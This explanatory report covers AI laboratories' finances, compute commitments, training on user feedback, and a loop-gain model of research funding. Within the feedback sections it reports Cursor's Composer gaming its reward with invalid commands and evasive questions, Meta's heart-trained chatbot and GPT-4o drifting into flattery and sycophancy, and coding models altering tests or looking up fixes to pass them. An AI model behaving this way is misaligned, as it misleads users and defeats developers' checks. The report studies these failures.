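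Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this for a fast-growing laboratory with rich suppliers. Lenders put up more than five times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, and the company's chip-lease debt has since reached $71 billion, according to Forkast, about twice the sum in the deal Hutcheson studied. But Broadcom guarantees 87 per cent of the original chip loans, so the case mostly shows lenders' faith in Broadcom. Only the unguaranteed $4.5 billion tests whether they would lend against Anthropic's promise to pay and the resale value of its chips. Broadcom's own business also depends on AI spending, so its guarantee would be weakest in a general slump, when lenders would be most likely to call on it.

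### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A company has to order compute before it knows how many customers it will have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that too much capacity reduces margins, while too little sends customers to a rival. According to 24/7 Wall St., Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told an interviewer that "really small movements in monthly or weekly growth rates" lead to very different outcomes within a year or two. Sales that grow by 10 per cent a month rise almost tenfold in two years, while sales that grow by 8 per cent a month rise a little more than sixfold. A company that ordered for the higher rate but grew at the lower one would have over 50 per cent more capacity than it needed.

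Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The lower figures come from the October prospectus and mostly count only some types of contract, such as cloud purchases without chip leases, and the company has signed new contracts since. The latest total, from a filing of 10 November, is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It includes leases that have not yet begun, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

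Anthropic has $70.7 billion due under its contracts in the twelve months to September 2027, more than three times the roughly $21.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the previous twelve. That increase is close to the rate at which the cost of training frontier models has been rising. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for a minimum amount of capacity even if it uses less.

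Customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It is offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. The company said in its prospectus that it had to expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expected growth to slow.

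If Anthropic's sales stayed at the $81 billion run rate it reported for the end of October, it would take in $344 billion by the end of 2030 and have to pay about $550 billion for compute and other costs. This assumes that costs other than compute stay at their third-quarter rate of about $23 billion a year, excluding non-cash donations. The gap of $205 billion is less than the roughly $250 billion Anthropic should have in hand after the November share sale, but a lasting fall of about a seventh in sales would use up the rest. The estimate is rough, since it also ignores interest, but it suggests that investors have already paid for several years of rising compute at Anthropic.

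This makes the pace hard to reduce. Anthropic would save little by cancelling a training run on chips it has to pay for anyway, and if it lost customers, it would at first have more of those chips free for research. Its research compute would have to shrink only later, when contracts ended and investors declined to fund new ones.

Some of the commitments included in the total can be cancelled. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back when demand is high. By October the two companies had signed further deals, which raised the potential value of all their agreements to $120.5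 billion.

### OpenAI in autumn 2026

Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. But at the end of November the run rate was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20 per cent below the company's internal expectations. These figures come from anonymous sources of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Forlini (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

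The sources at least partly blamed OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester praised its ability to operate a computer but preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming. Google's latest model was also gaining customers.

Raising money became harder in the same period. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors, at a price that would value the company at $1.4 trillion or more. Too few investors came forward, and it lowered its target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest.

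If OpenAI had expected a run rate of about $62 billion by the end of November, its sales were by then about $1 billion a month below expectations, and the total shortfall over the two months was probably less than $2 billion. It had raised $19 billion less than its original target. The proportions are similar to those in the valuation example, where a small shortfall in sales led to a much larger loss of capital.

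Flat sales may not be the main cause, however. OpenAI set its target at the end of a quarter of rapid growth, so some investors may have refused the price before they knew that sales had stalled. Anthropic had also just gone public at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that investors had first expected, which made a price of $1.25 trillion for its slower-growing rival harder to justify. According to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), investors worried most about the valuation, and next about OpenAI's ability to raise cash. The second worry can be self-fulfilling, because investors who hold back for fear that others will do the same make it harder for OpenAI to raise cash.

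OpenAI has time to recover. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and it expects to use $45 billion of cash this year, so at that rate the money would last almost three years. The lower valuation it was seeking was still nearly 50 per cent above its mid-year valuation of $852 billion. Its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, and the company said advertising was growing fast. The financing loop had slowed by December, but there was no sign yet that OpenAI had cut research to save money. If it keeps tripling its compute spending each year, as Epoch AI estimates it has been doing, the cash will run out much sooner unless sales pick up.

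The effects reached other companies within a day. On 4 December, after the *Journal*'s report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12 per cent and Nvidia's fell 8 per cent. The report was only part of the reason, because a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also unsettled investors. When a chip maker's shares fall, it has less to invest in its customers.

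### The Bank of England's warning

In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) noted that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years by some industry estimates, and that about half would come from outside finance, mostly debt. By November 2026, the Bank was also concerned about how companies were arranging this debt. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that this made trouble in one area increasingly likely to spread to others.

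Hutcheson's case study illustrates most of the risks that worry the Bank. A lender to AI XPV Platform depends on Anthropic's rent, Broadcom's guarantee and the resale price of used chips, all of which would weaken if customers bought less AI than investors expect. Much of the obligation is also off the balance sheets of the companies that would have to pay it. The Bank estimates, as Morningstar reports, that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion and could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

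The usual reply is that demand for AI is real, and the ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is good evidence for this. In April, according to Axios, paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because Anthropic lacked capacity, and by the third quarter the company was paying a premium to get more. In a bubble built on circular deals, sellers would normally have trouble filling the capacity they had ordered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic and also buy its products, but the company has more than 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year.

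The Bank does not dispute this, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. But it warns that expectations can fall while customers keep buying. Anthropic's contracts will cost an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, compared with its present sales of $81 billion. Even if customers spent a third more than they do today, their payments would not cover the cost of those contracts alone. In November, OpenAI's customers were still paying about $50 billion a year, but investors held back.

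The Bank also thinks AI companies may be borrowing enough to push up interest rates worldwide. Higher rates would slow the financing loop even if sales grew as planned. If investors in the invented laboratory wanted a return of 25 per cent a year instead of 20, its value today would fall from $482 billion to $410 billion. Governments would also pay more to borrow, including any that borrowed to build their own models.

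## What users' data and behaviour add to the next model

Customers give AI companies information as well as money. A request shows what somebody wants done, and the user's next move often shows whether the model did it. The data loop runs on five kinds of such information:

- Requests: the questions and tasks people bring to a model. Developers use them as practice material and as the basis of tests, even if nobody has judged the answers.
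- Explicit ratings: a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. Their meaning is fairly clear, but few users leave one.
- Implicit signals: keeping suggested code, rewording a question, complaining or giving up. These are plentiful but need interpretation.
- Records of agents at work: an agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. A full record helps the developer find the step where a job went wrong.
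- Unforeseen uses: tasks for which the developer did not design or test the model. These mostly change what the developer decides to measure.

### From a reaction to a training signal

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models of early 2022 on users' requests and the judgement of paid contractors, a method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). It collected requests that people had typed into a trial page for its models and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, much as ChatGPT's trainers did later. The contractors also wrote some of the requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers to about 13,000 requests. The contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally,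 OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a request, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Most of the questions used to train InstructGPT came from users, but contractors wrote the example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Developers have since let users do the contractors' work at each step, by writing example answers, giving feedback that trains the reward model, or providing the reward directly.

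Tencent, a Chinese technology company, takes example answers for training from programmers' finished work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Tencent's software records the text before and after the cursor and waits until the programmer has moved on. Whatever code then fills the gap becomes the correct answer. A second model trims this code to the length of one suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and passwords.

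Among more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months. The team kept improving its filters and its mix of examples during that time, so the gain reflects engineering as well as data. The model's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. Some of the training examples had an empty answer to teach the model when to suggest nothing, which probably explains part of the difference.

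In 2025 Cursor, an American maker of programming software, trained its completion model, Tab, using users' acceptance of its suggestions as the reward. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the scoring, in which an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance therefore scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance scores −0.15. The model gets its best score by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

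This method requires data from the current version of the model, so after each adjustment Cursor has to release the new version and record how users respond. Each round took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions. Nearly all the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. That makes the product less distracting, but it is little evidence that the model became better at programming.

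Cursor later applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it against standard tests and releases it. In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

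The training also accidentally rewarded two kinds of evasion. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. Cursor noticed both and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues think such tricks are easier to catch in live use than in simulation because real users complain about useless answers, but users are less likely to complain about behaviour they like.

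### When users reward the wrong thing

Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would attach a heart to a message from its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in a training set of a million examples to give the model enough to learn from. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta later observed.

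Meta then trained the chatbot to earn hearts, while keeping separate rewards for helpfulness and safety based on paid annotators' judgements. The company tested three versions on the public, each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight given to hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
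| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

When Meta trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions, the main effect was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The chatbot also said goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. At the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes replied to gibberish by saying goodbye several times in a row. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

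OpenAI had a more serious problem of this kind in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern researchers call sycophancy.

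OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats, and OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the effects. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is uncertain.

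Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because, like the added reward, it largely measured whether users approved.

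Wider use exposed the problem within two days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The episode also drew attention to a use OpenAI had not foreseen: many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less a year earlier. In response, OpenAI added sycophancy to the tests that a model must undergo before release.

### Learning from complaints

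Complaints should be more useful than praise, since the user often explains what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this on two public collections of conversations. In one, users often praised a model for answering a harmful request, which is a good reason not to train on praise alone. The researchers used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, giving it the user's complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. They then trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

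On a test of 80 short questions, one of the small models, Vicuna, scored 6.1 out of 10 before training, 6.4 after training on rewrites made without the complaints, and 6.9 after training on rewrites made with them. On longer and harder questions, its score rose from 26 to 28 without the complaints but fell to 23 with them. The other model, Mistral, also did much worse on the hard questions when its training included the complaints. One possible reason is that the hard questions already contained clear instructions, and training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

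Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the problem is how researchers measure the benefit of feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked two models to repair 2,000 of them with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 per cent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78 per cent. The larger model failed to repair fewer errors without feedback, but feedback fixed a similar share of each model's failures, about two-thirds for the larger and three-fifths for the smaller.

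On 1,000 examples from real conversations, feedback raised success from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller. In cases where only the repair made with feedback had succeeded, an automated judge comparing the two repairs chose the successful one only 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. Experiments that rely on automated judges, as Liu and colleagues' did, could therefore understate what users contribute.

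The results on real conversations are weaker than those on planted errors. A repair counted as successful if it addressed the user's complaint, which favours a model that was given the complaint. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these cases. The experiment also tested whether feedback improves a revised answer, which is easier to show than that it improves the next model.

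Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models directly on users' follow-up messages, without anyone having to label the conversations. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a sentence and complains. The researchers show the model the original request again with the complaint attached, and measure how this changes the probability the model assigns to each word of its first answer. Training then discourages the words that became less likely and encourages those that became more likely.

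One study trained models on 14,000 real conversations between users and older versions of ChatGPT. A model with 8 billion parameters improved by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on five standard measures. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and programming problems. These gains are modest, but the method is cheap and the conversations were with models other than the ones being trained.

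Records of people working with agents have produced larger gains. For *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used an automated judge to label 125,528 records of people using coding agents. After the opening request, 20 per cent of users' messages were negative and 3.5 per cent were positive. Satisfied users usually just made their next request. More than half of the complaints were about faulty execution, and another fifth were about misunderstandings.

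The team first trained a model to imitate all the recorded work, whatever users had thought of it. It solved 54.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in public software. A second model, trained on the same records to make the stretches of work that users had approved more likely and those they had rejected less likely, solved 59.8 per cent. The difference was larger on the company's internal test, where the second model scored 28.1 per cent and the first 14.8. Since both models learned from the same sessions, the difference measures the value of knowing where users had objected. Deleting the rejected work from the training data produced a worse model than imitating everything, probably because much of the rejected code was still useful as an example.

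Most sessions contain no clear verdict from the user. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a critic, a model that scores an agent's work, on 24 features of the agent's behaviour as well as the few verdicts available. On software tasks where the choice among eight attempts could make a difference, the success rate was 15.9 percentage points higher when the critic chose than when the choice was random.

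### What one more user adds

The value of a large customer base depends on whether data from one customer improves the product for others. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, the economists Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, a company pools its users' data, so that one programmer's correction helps everyone. In within-user learning, the company gets better at serving a particular customer through repeated use, as when a chatbot remembers that someone is vegan. That memory may keep the person from switching to a rival, but it doesn't help new customers and adds very little to the next model.

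Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who studied real conversations, had to separate feedback that applies to all users from feedback that reflects one user's preferences. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should have been vegan, which does not mean that all pasta recipes should be vegan. By their automated count, 47.9 per cent of the feedback applied to anyone asking the same question. A developer that trained on all the feedback without sorting it would teach its model many preferences that most users do not share.

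Pooling data does not guarantee a growing lead. A telephone becomes more useful whenever another person gets one, but a chatbot improves with a new user only if the company learns something new from that person's data. In Oxera's *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright warn that treating these effects as the same leads to exaggerated claims of lock-in. In their 2023 model, a company's advantage depends partly on how quickly its product improves as data accumulates. If the improvement levels off early, a much smaller rival can catch up.

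There is little published evidence on where the benefit of more user data levels off for language models. Dong and colleagues trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 examples of Python code and saw no plateau, but they measured only how closely the model's suggestions resembled what users had written. They call the supply of such data inexhaustible and expect it to become the main barrier to competitors. A sevenfold range in one programming language is not enough to support either claim. Their main result suggests that a modest customer base can be sufficient. For that result they used 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the about 2.7 million requests Tencent's users made each day. Tencent had to discard many unusable records to get those examples, but it would still have needed far less than Cursor's volume.

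More data can still help by exposing rarer faults, but it helps less and less. Collecting 100 examples of a fault that occurs once in 1,000 requests takes about 100,000 requests. For a fault that occurs once in a million, it takes about 100 million, and fixing that fault improves only a thousandth as many answers as fixing the first.

Measuring small improvements also requires many prompts. Meta's test used a million prompts per version, which narrowed the smaller gain in hearts only to between 0.7 and 18.7 per cent. Detecting a gain of 1 per cent would take at least 77 million prompts per version. A service with Cursor's 400 million requests a day could collect that many for two versions in about nine hours, while one with a tenth of the traffic would need almost four days. A large customer base therefore lets a developer make small improvements more often, which matters most for products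 updated several times a day.

### Whose data the laboratories can use

Developers do not necessarily train on all the data they receive from users. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, states that the company trains on people's conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers unless they choose to share it.

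Anthropic moved closer to this arrangement in 2025. Until then, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), it had trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, users of the Free, Pro and Max plans must choose whether to allow training on their chats if they want to keep using Claude. The company keeps the data of those who agree for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days. The terms cover programming sessions on those plans but exclude business, government and education customers and anyone using the API, including through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

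GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, followed in 2026. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub trains on data from individual users of its Copilot programming assistant from 24 April unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are again exempt. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that training on data from Microsoft's own employees had already raised acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions.

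These rules weaken the link between revenue and data. Businesses bring in most of Anthropic's revenue and so help fund its research, but by default Anthropic doesn't train on their data. A student on the free plan pays nothing but may supply useful corrections. Business customers can still influence the next model, because Anthropic learns from their complaints and purchases which skills are worth improving. It can then build practice tasks for those skills without copying anyone's data.

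Much of the best information also goes to whoever makes the application. If a programmer uses a laboratory's model through another company's editor, that company can see whether the programmer keeps the code. The laboratory usually sees only the requests that reach its API, and by default it cannot train on them. The editor company may use its records to train a competing model, as Cursor has done with Tab and Composer.

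OpenAI has far more individual users than Anthropic, and so more of their chats to draw on, but Anthropic overtook it in sales in 2026. The extra data was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead. The companies differ in too many other ways for this rough comparison to show that the data has little value.

### Substitutes for users

In mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check the answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, an early version of the DeepSeek-R1 model released in January 2025. It started with a model trained on ordinary text and gave it problems with known answers. A simple program checked each result, and reinforcement learning made successful reasoning more likely. This stage needed no customers and no human examples of reasoning. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition,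 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

Developers build practice environments for programming. The Qwen Team takes a fault that volunteers have already fixed in a public software project, restores the project to its earlier state and asks the model to repair the fault. The team then uses the project's own tests to check the repair. This method can produce a very large number of tasks, but models can also pass the tests without doing the work, such as by looking up the original fix or altering the tests. On three benchmarks, cheating fell from 28.57 per cent of outcomes to 0.56 per cent after the team began checking task quality and monitoring the model's behaviour. The share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 40 to 61 per cent.

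That gain of about 20 points is far larger than Composer's gains from live use, though the tests and starting points differ too much for a direct comparison. Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated environments and adds live training on top. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it.

Synthetic data, or training examples written by a model, can replace some of the data people would otherwise supply. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the improvement on hard questions came from having a stronger model write the answers. A developer behind the frontier can often find a stronger model to use this way. The leading developer has to rely on its own models, for example by giving them more time to work on a problem and then training the next model on the best results.

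Automated judges can also supply ratings. GitHub built one to score Copilot's edit suggestions, which let the company train on a much larger store of unlabelled code. But judges tend to miss the same errors as the models they judge. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used their larger model as a judge, it chose the correct repair 88 per cent of the time for errors it could fix unaided, and 72 per cent for errors it could fix only with feedback. Users' corrections are therefore most valuable for the kinds of error that automated judges assess least reliably.

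Developers can also pay experts to provide corrections. At most, about 126,000 of the messages in the Qwen Team's records contained clear praise or criticism. If an expert took half an hour to produce each equivalent judgement and charged $100 an hour, the set would cost $6.3 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic seems to have spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. Replacing Cursor's 400 million daily requests would cost $40 million a day, even at 10 cents each. However, the published gains from that kind of data are small, and much of the improvement is in the timing of suggestions in one product.

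A programmer who has to live with the code knows more about what it should do than an expert hired to grade it, and paying the expert more does not easily change that. Han and colleagues similarly object that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may have preferences that don't match the public's. Yet Meta still needed those annotators to keep its chatbot helpful once it had begun training on users' heart reactions.

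Information about unforeseen uses is the hardest kind to buy, because experts mostly answer the questions a developer has thought to ask. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance before April 2025, but that work had not become part of the company's pre-release checks. OpenAI changed its priorities only because of a faulty update and the number of people who were by then bringing personal problems to ChatGPT.

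## How strongly the loop speeds up progress

Sales, investors' money and users' corrections all help to build the next model, but a feedback loop can exist without making much difference. A microphone near its own loudspeaker produces a faint echo or a howl, depending on how much of the sound returns each time round. The equivalent quantity for an AI company is loop gain, the percentage rise in the research budget that one turn of the loop produces from an initial 1 per cent rise.

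### Loop gain

Loop gain is the percentage by which sales rise when research compute rises by 1 per cent, multiplied by the percentage by which the research budget rises when sales rise by 1 per cent.

Suppose that doubling a company's research compute raises its sales by half. Doubling a number takes about 70 successive rises of 1 per cent, and raising it by half takes about 41, so each extra 1 per cent of research compute brings about 0.58 per cent more sales. If the research budget rises by the same percentage as sales, the gain is also 0.58.

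A donor who adds 1 per cent to the budget for a single year leaves it 0.58 per cent higher the next year and 0.34 per cent higher the year after, with the effect gradually dying out. If the donor pays every year, the budget rises towards a level about 2.4 per cent higher, which is the sum of 1 + 0.58 + 0.34 + 0.20 and so on, or 1/(1 − 0.58). If the gain were one instead of 0.58, a single donation would raise the budget permanently. If it were above one, the effect would grow every year until the company ran short of customers, chips or ideas.

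When growth is steady, the gain is also the share of it that comes from the loop. Each year's proportional growth is the gain times the previous year's growth, plus growth from outside the loop, such as from cheaper chips or customers who have just discovered the product. The table applies this to research compute that triples every year, assuming that each turn of the loop takes one year and the budget follows sales one for one.

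| Rise in sales from doubling research compute | Loop gain | Multiplier | Yearly growth without the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.1-fold |
| 50% | 0.58 | 2.4 | 1.6-fold |
| 75% | 0.81 | 5.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 100% | 1.00 | no limit | none |

Investors can push the gain well above these values. In the earlier valuation example, sales a tenth below expectations cut the money raised from investors by a third. A laboratory that got half its budget from customers and half from investors would then lose about 22 per cent of its budget, or 2.2 per cent for each 1 per cent of lost sales. This would raise a gain of 0.58 to 1.3. If investors thought the shortfall was temporary, the value of the shares would fall by only a tenth and the gain would stay at 0.58. A change in investors' expectations can therefore switch the loop between fading and self-sustaining, even if the technology stays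 the same. A company with long contracts and a large cash reserve, such as Anthropic, would have a very low gain for several years because it would hardly have to adjust its budget when sales changed.

The multiplier builds up faster when each turn of the loop is shorter. In one turn, a laboratory obtains chips, runs experiments, trains a model, sells it and orders more capacity. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, so a turn might take a year when chips are available. Waiting for new data centres could extend it to three years. With a gain of 0.58, a lasting push of 1 per cent grows to 2.1 per cent after three years if each turn takes one year, but only to 1.6 per cent if each takes three.

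Both sensitivities are hard to measure because everything in the industry has been rising at once. Anthropic's sales grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on research compute grew about fivefold. Those figures would imply a sensitivity of 1.6, and a runaway loop, only if the extra compute had caused all the sales growth. In fact the sales paid for much of the compute, so the causation ran both ways. Some of the sales growth also came from earlier research, from customers learning to use the product and from business that OpenAI lost. A clean measurement would need a laboratory whose research budget changed for reasons unrelated to its prospects.

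### A loop without customers

Economists have built similar loops into larger models. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI automation would affect the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", the amount of computation available multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. More effective compute lets AI take over more human tasks. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

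Software in GATE improves according to a rule that economists use for many technologies:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here *S* is the efficiency already reached, *I* is spending on software research, and the other letters are constants. If φ is positive, the easy discoveries come first and each further improvement costs more, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if research spending grows too. If φ and λ are equal, for example, efficiency grows at the same rate as spending.

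Chips also cost more when the world's stock of them grows quickly. In GATE, the cost of expansion rises more than quadratically with its speed, partly because a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. With illustrative values of 3 for the exponent and 1 for the scale of the effect, each added chip costs 2.3 times as much as it would without bottlenecks if the stock doubles in a year, and 4.3 times as much if it triples.

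This limit matters more for the industry than for any one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow by taking capacity from others. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20 per cent share would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could add compute only as fast as factories produced it, however much their revenue grew. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026.

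In GATE, a benevolent planner divides output between consumption and investment to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. The model has no companies, customers or investors, and in the basic version the planner knows in advance how AI will develop. The planner therefore invests whenever the future benefit justifies it, even if nobody could charge for that benefit, whereas a commercial laboratory can invest only what customers pay or what investors expect them to pay. Two optional settings narrow this difference by making the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research, or by making it unsure how much compute automation requires, so that it learns from results. But GATE simulations still cannot isolate the effect of sales, because the loop they describe depends on AI's value to society, and a planner could sustain it without a revenue loop.

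Other models leave out money and address whether AI systems that do research could keep improving their own software on a fixed stock of chips. The key number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, which *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) calls *r*. If *r* is above one, progress accelerates, much as it would with a loop gain above one. A laboratory could have such a loop without selling anything.

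### From better models to higher sales

The release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 is the best recent test of whether better models bring higher sales. Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in the following quarter, from $9 billion to $30 billion. According to You and Bye, coding agents may have crossed a threshold of usefulness at about that time, as chatbots did with ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's revenue surged after ChatGPT, but its growth had slowed to a threefold rise by 2024.

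The researchers You and Bye separate revenue growth due to progress (more capable models) from growth due to diffusion (wider adoption of existing models). Only growth due to progress should count when measuring how sensitive sales are to research. Revenue from diffusion also pays for chips, but it would have arrived even if research had stopped. The two researchers expect that if models stopped improving, diffusion would almost certainly keep revenue growing for a while.

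The timing of the surge suggests that progress caused it, rather than diffusion. Programmers had been able to buy Claude for years, and ordinary diffusion does not usually speed up when a company is already taking in billions. The later pattern looks more like diffusion, because Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026 although laboratories were still releasing better models. Progress past each threshold may start a new wave of adoption, which then continues through diffusion. In that case the sensitivity is high just after a threshold and low between thresholds, and an average such as 0.58 could be wrong for most individual years.

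The surge also went to Anthropic, which had less compute than OpenAI. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had 1.9. Press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill for the year at a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. The aim of the research evidently mattered as well as the amount.

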